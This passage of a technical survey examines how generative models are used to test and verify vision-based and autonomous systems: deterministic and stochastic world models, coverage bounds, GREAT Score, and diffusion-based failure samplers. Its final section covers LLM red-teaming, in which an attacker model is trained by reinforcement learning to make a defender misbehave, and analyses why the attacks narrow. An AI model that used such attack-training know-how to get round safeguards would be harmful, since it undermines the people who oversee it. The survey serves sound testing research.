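Latent numbers let a generator show the same position in different conditions, but they make proofs harder. A verifier has to consider every latent vector at every step, so the range of possible paths can grow until the result is useless. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent numbers, so that the model draws exactly one image for each state.

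In four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, this model was both more accurate than a GAN and easier to verify. Its mean squared error was 3 to 17 times lower, and the calculated regions of possible states were 2 to 637 times smaller. Training also penalised any difference between the controller's action on a generated image and its action on the real one. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the penalty cut the average deviation between real and simulated paths from 3.05% of the range of states to 0.07%.

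The action penalty measures whether an image error changes the controller's actions, which pixel distance doesn't. But it fits the surrogate to one controller. Geng and colleagues found that when they gave the penalty too much weight, the images became very inaccurate while the actions stayed correct. Such a surrogate could get wrong the image features that the next version of the controller relies on.

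A single image per state is enough when the simulator draws only one. On a real road, the same position looks different at noon and at dusk. A model without latent numbers can show only one of the two, so its design leaves every other lighting condition outside the search set. The researchers acknowledge that large changes in lighting may be a problem for their method.

An early version of their paper proposed a statistical link to the real system. The tester runs the real system and the surrogate from the same starting states, records how far their paths diverge, and widens the proof's safety margin by a high percentile of that divergence. The wider margin covers the divergence in most new runs from the same distribution of starting states. The latest version leaves the link to future work and says that the certificates hold only for the surrogate.

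### Surrogates with physical latent numbers

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) keeps the variation but gives it a physical meaning. Its main example is a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The latent number in the colour model is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range therefore covers stated conditions, whereas the range of an ordinary GAN's latent vector doesn't correspond to any conditions a tester could name. It is also easier to see what is missing. The model has no latent number for rain or darkness, so a proof based on it does not cover either.

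The paper compares its models with earlier GANs on held-out frames from a driving simulator. It uses structural similarity, which measures how well the patterns in two images agree and equals 1 when the images are identical. In greyscale, the new model scored 0.713 and the GAN 0.449. In colour, the scores were 0.823 and 0.489.

These scores don't measure what a search could reach. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers fixed the GANs' latent vector at the centre of its range for every frame. They compared each real frame with one generated image for the same state, and didn't search for a latent vector that matched it better. A reconstruction test would have given the GANs a score at least as high, and possibly much higher. The colour comparison is even more lopsided, because the new model received the true height of the sun in each frame.

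The same problem affects the paper's comparison on the taxiing aircraft, where the smaller GAN by Katz and colleagues scored 0.849 and the best new model 0.904. That GAN uses its latent numbers to show or hide the centreline's dashes, so with the numbers fixed, it can't match both frames with a dash and frames without one. But it had seen the held-out frames during training, which may have raised its score. The braking GANs' training data is unpublished, so Akinwande and colleagues can't say whether those GANs had also seen the test frames.

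The new models may well be better stand-ins for the simulator, because the differences in the braking task are large. But to find out which of two surrogates covers more real frames, a tester should let the latent numbers of both vary.

The paper's most complete result is for the less realistic surrogate, the older greyscale GAN, which has a similarity score of 0.449. The researchers divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. For the more faithful colour model, they had settled just over 80% of the cells when they published, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed.

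The two surrogates led to almost the same number of cells with a crash, 3,464 and 3,498, mostly because the car cannot avoid crashing in many of the cells. At full braking, the car in the benchmark slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so in nearly a third of the grid it is too close and too fast to stop in time, whatever the camera shows. The similar counts are therefore weak evidence that both surrogates represent the camera well.

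Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogates to the camera. They trained and tested the new models on simulated frames, so the models would first need to be tested against real photographs.

### How many real inputs are enough

Suppose a tester takes n independent held-out inputs and finds a close enough match for every one. The formula that limits a failure rate after a run of successful trials then limits the missing mass m too. At 95% confidence,

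m ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≤ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This limit holds even if the optimiser is imperfect, because any match it finds does exist. Missing a match only makes the test harder to pass.

| Real inputs, all matched | Missing mass at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | below one in a million |

If the search finds no match for some inputs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n with one miss and 10.5/n with five, for large n. The tester has to count every miss, including those that look like optimiser errors, unless a better search finds a match.

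The limit applies only to the source that supplied the inputs. If 3,000 photographs all come from one city in summer, the limit doesn't cover other cities or seasons. Katz and colleagues had 10,000 images, which would have given a limit of 0.03% if the images had been held out and all had passed. Even then, the limit would have applied only to a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, with positions and headings spread evenly rather than as they occur in normal taxiing.

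The inputs also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. For a controller, it often makes more sense to count whole drives. A braking run in the benchmark used by Akinwande and colleagues lasts up to 238 frames. If the surrogate couldn't produce 0.1% of frames and these were spread at random, about 21% of full-length runs would contain at least one such frame. A tester can check every frame in n independent drives. If every frame has a match, fewer than about 3/n of drives from that source should contain a frame that the surrogate can't produce.

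The assumption made by Ma and colleagues covers every possible image, so successful matches can show only that exceptions are rare, not that there are none. To rule out a missing kind of input that makes up one input in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 random inputs. Collecting examples of a suspected kind takes far fewer. If the generator matches all of 300 independent photographs of wheelchair users from one source, the tester can say that it misses fewer than about 1% of that source's photographs of wheelchair users.

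A tester with n labelled photographs could also run the detector on them directly. If it makes no mistakes, its failure rate is below about 3/n by the same formula. The reconstruction test gives no better limit on a single detector's average failure rate. But it needs no labels, and its result still holds when the developer changes the detector, because it describes the generator. It also measures how much of the real data a search or proof over the generator's outputs applies to, including unphotographed inputs near the photographed ones.

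## What robustness results on generated inputs show

A reconstruction test can show that a search set leaves out some real inputs, but not whether the system fails on them. Missing inputs make a test result too favourable only if the system does worse on them than on the inputs the generator covers. Researchers have good evidence that generators leave things out, but much less direct evidence that an omission has hidden a real failure.

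The most direct test would be to train a generator without a known kind of image, search its outputs for failures of the system being tested, and then run that system on real images of the missing kind. None of the experiments described below did this, but they show that results on generated and real images can differ a lot, and some help distinguish missing data from other causes of the difference.

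### Classifiers look more robust on generated images

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) compared 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. The researchers ran AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, on 500 images generated by StyleGAN2. The attack could move each image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. RobustBench, a public benchmark, had already published results for the same attack on real test images. Both tests measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

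All 17 classifiers had higher robust accuracy on the generated images. The gap ranged from 4.9 to 14.2 percentage points and averaged 10.8. With 500 images, chance could account for about three points either way, so most of the gap is real.

If omitted images were the only cause of the result for one of these classifiers, StyleGAN2 would have to omit at least 17% of real images, even if the classifier failed on every omitted image. That is possible, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. StyleGAN2 may also generate images that are easier to classify than average. And because it was also trained on CIFAR-10, its images may resemble the classifiers' own training images.

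The three classifiers with the smallest gaps, from 4.9 to 7.4 points, were the three trained on extra images from outside CIFAR-10. This fits with the generated test partly repeating the CIFAR-10 training data, since these classifiers depended less on that data. It also fits with the GAN leaving out some pictures, which the extra images may have taught these classifiers to handle.

The ranking of the classifiers also changed. The four that did best on generated images had all been trained partly on images from a diffusion model, and one of them ranked 11th on real images but 4th on generated ones. Testers who use generated images to choose between systems may therefore favour those trained on generated images, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

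On ImageNet, by contrast, four of five classifiers had lower robust accuracy on BigGAN images than on real ones. The comparison may be unfair because the RobustBench figures for ImageNet come from attacks with a different kind of limit on pixel changes. Malformed or mislabelled images would also lower a classifier's score, which could cancel out or outweigh the effect of missing data.

### Telling missing data from poor images

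Stutz and colleagues studied this with FONTS, a dataset generated by a program that they could search directly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter shifted, sheared, resized and rotated at random. The researchers searched the program's settings for letters that fooled a classifier. They also trained VAE-GANs on the letters and searched those.

With the true program, the search found clearly transformed letters. With the VAE-GANs, the changes were weaker and often affected only the boldness or small details of a letter. These weaker changes are poor evidence of missing data. The VAE-GANs may have been unable to produce stronger transformations, but the two searches also differed in other ways. The search with the program changed only the transformation and kept the typeface fixed, while the search with the VAE-GANs could also change boldness. Both searches used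 a limit of 0.3, but this is less than a third of a standard deviation in the VAE-GANs, while the full range of the program's horizontal shift is only −0.2 to 0.2.

Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hardest images each search found. When the search used the true FONTS program, this training considerably lowered the error on ordinary test images, especially when the classifier had few training examples. When it used VAE-GANs, the benefit remained on FONTS, was smaller on handwritten characters, and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA's celebrity faces, which are harder to model.

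Stutz and colleagues then skipped the generator and searched for difficult shifts and rotations of the real training images. This restored the benefit for both handwriting and clothing. The classifiers could still learn from hard examples, so the problem was with the VAE-GANs' examples. The generators may have been unable to make the useful images, or they may have made them badly. Stutz and colleagues emphasise the second explanation, and most of their generated faces were unrealistic.

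Another of their experiments shows that wrong labels can remove the benefit of training on generated images, even without a new gap in the data. They replaced the separate generators for each class with a single VAE-GAN trained on the same letters from all the classes. The search then sometimes turned one letter into another but kept the old label. Training on these images made the classifier slightly worse than ordinary training did, even on FONTS.

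A weak attack can also make a classifier seem robust. When Stutz and colleagues made adversarial images of handwriting and clothing for one network and tried them on another, success rates could fall from 80% or more to 10% or less. A low success rate is therefore little evidence about coverage unless the tester knows that the attack was strong.

### An experiment that would settle the question

FONTS would be good for testing the effect of missing data, because its program can supply as many real examples of any kind as the tester needs.

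1. Train one generator on all the typefaces, and a second on the same number of letters but with no handwriting-style typefaces.
2. Train a third generator on everything but stop early, so that its images are poorer than those of the other two.
3. Train two classifiers, one that has seen handwriting-style letters and one that has not and often gets them wrong.
4. Search each generator for failures of each classifier, with the same method and the same number of queries.
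5. Compare the results with each classifier's true error on handwriting-style letters from the program.

If missing data causes overconfidence, the first generator should expose the weak classifier, while the second should make the two classifiers look about equally good. The third should still expose the weakness but produce more false alarms. The tester could then add handwriting-style letters to the second generator's training data a few at a time, to find out how common they must be for the search to find the failures.

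The main result would be unsurprising, because a search can't find a failure on letters that the generator never makes. How often the gaps left by ordinary training coincide with failures is harder to predict. A tester could measure this by reconstructing held-out photographs with an ordinary generator, then comparing the system's error on the photographs the generator matches badly with its error on those it matches well. If the error is no higher on the badly matched photographs, the gaps do little harm to an estimate of that system's average error. It may well be higher, because a rare kind of photograph is hard for both a generator and a classifier if they learned from the same data, but this remains an inference until someone measures it.

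### Why more samples don't help

The main proposal in *GREAT Score* is a way to estimate robustness from generated images without running any attacks. For a generated image G(z) with the correct class c, the local score is

g(G(z)) = √(π/2) · max{f_c(G(z)) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(G(z)), 0}.

Here f_k is the classifier's confidence in class k, between 0 and 1. If the classifier gives the right class 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, the image's score is about 1.25 × 0.7, or 0.88. If it misclassifies the image, the image's score is 0. The GREAT Score is the average of these scores over many generated images.

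Li and colleagues present a theorem that this average is a certified lower bound on the classifier's true average robustness "with respect to G". An image's true robustness is its distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Because the average is taken with respect to the generator G, the claim covers only images that G makes, in the proportions it makes them.

A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't hold for every classifier. Its proof uses a result about functions averaged over random noise added to their input. That result doesn't apply to the GREAT Score, where the randomness is in the latent vector but the attacker changes the finished image. Suppose a generator makes nearly the same image every time, and a classifier labels it correctly with complete confidence but gives a different label once the image is changed by 0.01. The GREAT Score is then 1.25,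 although the true distance is 0.01.

In the experiments, the score stayed below the distance at which an attack succeeded, both on 20 individual images and on average for all 17 classifiers. But an attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance, and all of these classifiers were robustly trained. An ordinary classifier is often both very confident and easy to fool, so testers should use the score to rank robustly trained classifiers, not as a guarantee.

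A second theorem concerns sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n generated images is within ε of the generator's true average if

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε².

The theorem requires about 32,000 images to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues used 500, so it guarantees only an error below 0.80, which is larger than any of their uncalibrated scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, gives a tighter limit of 0.076 for 500 images.

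Neither figure accounts for images that the generator leaves out, and neither does the earlier limit on a failure rate. Suppose a generator never draws wheelchair users, who make up 1% of real pedestrians, and a detector's average robustness is 0 on them and 0.5 on the pedestrians the generator can draw. If the generator draws all other pedestrians in the right proportions, the true average is 0.495.

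| Generated images | Sampling error, 95% limit | Error in the overall average from the gap | Error if applied to wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.076 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.0076 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.00076 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Only the sampling error shrinks.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that GREAT Score depends on a generator close to the true data distribution. They calculated scores with five GANs and a diffusion model, and compared each ranking of classifiers with the RobustBench ranking. Generators with higher inception scores gave rankings closer to RobustBench's. This is a reason to use a better generator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. When Ravuri and Vinyals tightened the limits on BigGAN-deep's latent inputs, its inception score rose while its images became much less useful for training a classifier to recognise real photographs.

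### When an average carries over to real data

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how far average robustness can differ between generated and real images. They define average robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong, with a distance of zero for images it already gets wrong. If D is the real distribution and D̃ the generated one, then for any classifier h

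|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃).

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing real and generated images within each class, averaged over the classes.

The proof starts with a real image and its generated partner. An attacker can fool the classifier by moving from the real image to its partner and then to the partner's nearest error, so the real image's distance to its nearest error is at most the distance to its partner plus the partner's distance to its nearest error. Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the bound, and swapping real and generated images gives the other.

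Suppose a generator drops a mode that makes up a fraction m of the data, and every image in that mode is a distance d from the nearest image the generator makes. The Wasserstein distance pairs each missing image with a generated one at least d away, so the gap adds at least m·d. It adds exactly m·d if the generator replaces the missing images with extra copies of the nearest ones, and usually more if it spreads the extra images more widely. At a distance of 10, m·d is 0.1 for a mode that makes up 1% of the data and 0.00001 for one that makes up a millionth.

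An average can therefore be almost the same on generated and real data when the missing mode is rare. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the worst case. If wheelchair users are the missing 1%, the Wasserstein distance between them and the generated pedestrians is at least 10, which makes the bound useless.

The theorem also assumes that each class is as common in the generated data as in the real data. So it applies to a generator that leaves wheelchair users out of the class "pedestrian", but not to one that omits pedestrians altogether.

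No smaller limit holds for every classifier and pair of distributions. Sehwag and colleagues show this by moving every image part of the way towards its nearest error, which can make the difference in average robustness equal to the Wasserstein distance. If the real images are the ones closer to the errors, testing on generated images overstates average robustness by that full distance.

This distance is hard to estimate from samples, so the researchers propose a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both, and record how quickly its accuracy falls towards 50% as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. They prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC shows that two distributions are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close. For example, if a generator's only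 fault is that it misses a mode making up 1% of the real data, even the best discriminator is right only 50.5% of the time.

They tested ARC by training a classifier on a million images from each of seven generators and then attacking it on real CIFAR-10 test images.

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
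| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC correctly ranked the generators by how useful their images were for training, while FID did not. WGAN-ALP had one of the worst FIDs but was far more useful than DiffBigGAN. Labels may explain part of the difference. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN don't take a class as input, so a separate, very accurate classifier labelled their images, and all three ranked in the top four. The classifiers in this experiment were trained on generated images and tested on real ones, which is the reverse of an adversarial test. The results show that a good FID doesn't guarantee that robustness will carry over, but they don't show how much of the shortfall came from missing data.

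### Finding failures with text-to-image models

Wiles and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by looking for failures instead of estimating robustness. When their classifier mislabelled an Imagen picture, they used a captioning model to describe it and Imagen to generate more pictures from the description. If the classifier mislabelled the new pictures more often, the description pointed to a likely cause.

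Using the method, the researchers found that the classifier mistook 0.72% of generated flies on flowers for bees, about 500 times the rate for generated flies in general. It mistook 1.73% of crayfish in nets for chain-link fences, more than 3,700 times the usual rate. They then tried the same descriptions on other sources, with 30 images for each.

| Source | Flies labelled "bee": plain, on a flower | Crayfish labelled "chain-link fence": plain, in a net |
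|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0, 9 | 0, 4 |
| Google image search | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |

The result for flies in DALL·E 2 is clear, but the samples of real photographs are too small to establish how much the surroundings matter. If the surroundings made no difference, both bee mistakes would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time, and all four fence mistakes among the nets about 6% of the time. Whatever the true rates are, all six errors occurred on real photographs.

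Wiles and colleagues write that their approach can demonstrate failures but "cannot prove their absence", partly because the image generator may lack coverage. They add that this is equally true of images collected from the web and of a fixed dataset.

### Fixed test sets have gaps too

Every fixed test set also leaves things out, and a generator can combine features in ways that no photograph in the set does. A tester who rejects generators because of their gaps could end up with even less coverage.

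*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) strongly supports this argument. It tests detectors, which are programs meant to flag any image unlike a classifier's training data. CIFAR-10 photographs were the normal data, and the detectors had to flag pictures of house numbers. Six detectors were almost perfect on a fixed set of these pictures. Yoon and colleagues then trained StyleGAN2 on that set and searched its 64-dimensional latent space for pictures of house numbers that each detector would accept as normal.

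Each score below is the probability that a detector rates an image of a house number as more anomalous than a CIFAR-10 photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Fixed test set | Images found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.659 |
| OE | 0.997 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.616 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.488 |
| MD | 0.993 | 0.169 |

Scores were bound to fall in the second column, because it uses the hardest images the search could find. The differences between detectors are more informative. All six scored about the same on the fixed set, but under the search one stayed fairly reliable while another did much worse than guessing. The search revealed these differences without any new photographs, since the GAN had learned only from the fixed set.

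In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) tested combinations more systematically. Their dog classifier was right more than 99% of the time on ImageNet's validation photographs. They combined different values for weather, place, time of day, viewpoint and the dog's colour, removed the impossible combinations, and used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of the remaining 1,032. Accuracy was 98% for white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, but 66% for blue dogs seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains.

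Testing all 1,032 combinations took about 200 hours of computing on graphics processors. An optimiser that learned from earlier results found all of the worst 10% after trying about 300. Generated images have a big advantage over photographs here, because it would be hard to photograph every combination or go back for more pictures of the ones that looked worrying.

Few dogs are blue, so the lowest score in this example may matter little in practice. Le Coz and colleagues also noticed that Stable Diffusion tended to add umbrellas in the rain and sunglasses at the beach. A classifier that seems to fail on rain might be failing on umbrellas, and the test may contain few dogs in the rain without an umbrella. The researchers discarded any picture that CLIP didn't match to its own prompt among all the combinations. This removes many bad pictures, but it could also remove unusual good ones from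 the search set.

Generators can find failures that a fixed test set misses. But a search that finds no failures is less informative than a random sample of real inputs, because a tester can use the sample's size to calculate a limit on how much it is likely to have missed, and can't do this for a generator's gaps. Testers therefore gain most by using a generator and a random sample together.

### What to report

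The most useful addition to a generated test is a set of held-out real inputs. The tester runs the system on each one and also tries to reconstruct it with the generative model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has 3,000 photographs of pedestrians and finds a close generated match for 2,940. The detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of the matched photographs and in 9 of the 60 unmatched ones. Its error rate is then about 1% on inputs the search can reach and 15% on inputs it can't, or 1.3% overall. With only 60 unmatched photographs, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%, but the tester knows which kind of photograph to collect more of.

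Testing with several generators helps if their gaps differ. If each of three generators has a 10% chance of missing a particular kind of input, and the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if all three were trained on data without that kind of input, they will probably all miss it. The mistakes Wiles and colleagues found with Imagen recurred with DALL·E 2, so they weren't specific to one generator, but this doesn't show that the two have different gaps. To check for shared gaps, a tester can reconstruct the same photographs with each generator and count those that none can match.

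Researchers also need to report what the search covered, including the generator and its version, the limits on the latent vector, the guidance weight and prompts, the search method and number of queries, and the rule for discarding invalid images. A claim such as "the detector is robust" could then become "a search of 500,000 daytime scenes from this generator found no failures, and the generator could closely match 98% of our 3,000 photographs from one city in summer". The second claim is less impressive, but readers can judge whether it applies to a different city in winter.

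The scope of a test matters even when it finds a problem. Li and colleagues tested six online services that classify gender from a photograph, using a GAN trained on pictures of celebrities to generate 500 faces for each of several groups. Every service had a lower GREAT Score for faces with glasses than for those without, and for one service the score fell from 0.973 to 0.547. An attack on one of the services supported this result, cutting accuracy to 65.8% for generated faces with glasses and 89.0% for those without. These results are a good reason to test the services on real people who wear glasses, but they give no information about people whose faces the GAN doesn't generate. Another gender classifier also labelled the faces, and it may have made mistakes.

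## Generators trained to produce failures

In the tests described so far, a generator learned from ordinary data, and a separate search looked through its outputs for failures. Developers can also train the generator itself to produce failures. This saves the tester from running thousands of inputs that the system handles correctly, but it can also hide failures in a new way. A generator that starts out able to draw every kind of street scene may learn to produce little except sunset glare, because glare fools a pedestrian detector. If training rewards all failures equally, the generator can earn a high reward from glare alone and never produce scenes with wheelchair users, whom the detector also misses.

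Developers usually fix the failures that a test shows them, so the failures that the generator leaves out stay unfixed. Suppose glare causes 90% of a detector's failures and wheelchairs cause the other 10%, but the generator produces only the glare cases. After the developer fixes the glare problem, the generator may find no failures, although the detector still misses every wheelchair user. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses failure generators to help build a driving planner. Such a planner receives no examples of the kinds of collision that its generator leaves out.

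### Training a diffusion model towards failure

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced a method called DiFS. Its diffusion model generates disturbances instead of images. A disturbance x is a list of errors to add to a system's sensors or controls at each moment of a simulation. Let p(x) be its probability density in ordinary operation, and let ρ(x) be the safety margin that the system keeps, such as the smallest distance between two cars. A run counts as a failure if the margin is at most r. The model aims for the distribution

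p*(x) ∝ p(x) if ρ(x) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

A generator that matched p* would produce every kind of failure, each in its true proportion. Failures are too rare to supply the training data directly, so DiFS approaches them in stages.

1. Draw disturbances from p(x), simulate each one and record its margin. Train the model to produce disturbances for a requested margin.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the samples fall below, usually half.
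3. Request disturbances with margins between the threshold and failure, simulate them and add them to the data.
4. Lower the threshold to match the new samples, retrain on the low-margin data, and repeat until the threshold reaches r.

Near misses therefore lead the model towards failures. This might not work for a system that keeps a wide safety margin until it suddenly fails. The threshold would discard the disturbances closest to that failure, and the model, which learns increasingly from its own output, might never generate them again.

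### Coverage of known failures

Delecki and colleagues tried DiFS on five problems.

| Problem | Numbers in each disturbance | Failure | Simulations for the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 2 | The point lands in either of two corners | 10 million |
| Balanced pendulum | 100 | It tips more than 30 degrees | 20 million |
| Road intersection | 96 | Two cars come too close | 6 million |
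| Lunar lander | 400 | It lands outside the pad | 2 billion |
| F-16 autopilot | 1,200 | The aircraft hits the ground | 10 million |

To see what the true failures looked like, they used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing disturbances at random from p(x) and keeping those that caused a failure. They collected 1,000 failures for each problem. For the lander, this took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

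They compared these failures with 1,000 samples from each trained generator, using the Coverage score and a density score. Density is higher when generated samples lie where true failures are close together. One rival method, the cross-entropy method, fits a pair of bell-shaped clusters to the failures. The other, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

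| Problem | Method | Outputs that cause a failure | Density | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused failures most often but covered only 3% of the known ones. A tester who looked only at the number of failures would have preferred it to DiFS.

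DiFS scored about as well on the F-16 problem as a perfect generator would. But Delecki and colleagues found no separate clusters among its disturbances, so it doesn't test whether DiFS would miss a whole kind of failure. The lander problem is a better test because its disturbances form two clusters. DiFS scored somewhat below the 0.97 expected from a perfect generator on that problem.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the method to a car crossing a four-way intersection from any starting position and speed. The model generates errors in the car's view of one other vehicle. They trained a separate model for each direction that vehicle could come from, and spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting true failures.

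| Other vehicle's direction | Simulations | True failures | Collision rate: diffusion, cross-entropy | Coverage score: diffusion, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 21.3%, 0% | 0.80, – |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.5%, 1.3% | 0.90, 0.48 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.9%, 0.7% | 0.43, 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1.6%, 1.4% | 0.78, 0.38 |

In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method produced collisions nearly three times as often as the diffusion model but covered only about half as many of the known collisions. Wang and colleagues explain that to produce varied failures, a generator has to sample disturbances that are less likely to cause a collision.

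They conclude that coverage was high in every scenario, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.43 in the west, where more than half of the known failures had no generated failure nearby. The diffusion model still clearly beat its rival there. In the south, the model missed some rare collisions in which the vehicles moved sideways unusually. These came from odd steering after the impact and may not matter, but missing them barely lowered the score, and missing a rare failure that did matter would barely lower it either.

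### Failures that nobody has found

Researchers could measure coverage in these two studies only because random simulation had already found many failures to compare against. Testers of a highly reliable system don't have such a reference set.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, so the collision rate is probably below 0.15%. Collecting 1,000 collisions at the same speed would therefore probably take a year or more.

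Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the collisions largely followed one pattern. DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs, using much more plausible noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, so only five showed a fault in the planner. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS failures as more diverse, but nine collisions, with no reference set for comparison, are weak evidence for that. The experiment gives much clearer evidence that both methods can find failures that ordinary simulation misses.

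A reference set of failures, like a reference set of images, can lack the rarest kinds. It also contains only failures that the simulation allows. If a tester varies only the perceived position of one vehicle, no number of runs will reveal a failure caused by fog.

Testers can encourage variety without a reference set. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses an easier-to-run stand-in, such as a simulator, to predict where the real system will fail, then chooses realistic tests spread across different kinds of failure. On driving and robotics tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, including severe failures those methods missed. The other methods therefore had gaps, but the comparison doesn't measure how many failures the new method missed.

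### Language models that write test attacks

Developers also train one language model, the attacker, to write inputs meant to make another, the defender, misbehave. A judge model decides from the defender's response whether each attack worked, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attacks more likely. In co-training, the defender also learns to resist attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches during co-training.

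Two studies from November 2026 measured this narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 test requests, and used a neural network to turn each attack into a vector that represents its meaning. If d_b is the average distance between the attacks for request b, attack diversity retention is

ADR = Σ d_b(trained attacker) / Σ d_b(untrained attacker).

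A value of 1 means training left the spread of attacks unchanged, and 0.5 means it halved the spread. Three co-training runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate on its first try against an untrained defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Part of the narrowing came from attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to lie closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

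The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by comparing co-training with two variations, one with the defender frozen and one with the attacker's learning rate halved.

| Iteration | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |

Updating the defender seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each version ran only once. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. Retention in the three earlier co-training runs was only 0.70 to 0.76 by iteration 12, so 0.891 may be unusually high.

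Tava proposes that the narrowing comes from rewarding success alone. At all 72 updates in the earlier runs, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in the full set did. New attacks that most resembled a previous success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work. Training on the successes would therefore make the attacker repeat itself, and the repeated attacks would keep earning rewards.

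The way training scores attacks makes this worse. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attack's reward, which is 1 or 0, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Late in co-training, about 85% of attacks shared a common opening, and 62% of those worked, compared with 52% of the others. The average reward was about 0.605, with a standard deviation of 0.49. An attack without the common opening would score (0.52 − 0.605)/0.49, or about −0.17, on average, so training would discourage it even though it works more than half the time. The scores Tava recorded for such attacks around this stage averaged between −0.12 and −0.18.

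This explanation fits the records, but Tava didn't measure whether each update made particular attacks more likely, and didn't test a different reward. Narrowing may also depend on the set-up. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker a wide range of both goals and suggested approaches. The untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models, and among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs but made others collapse.

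### Varied wording and repeated strategies

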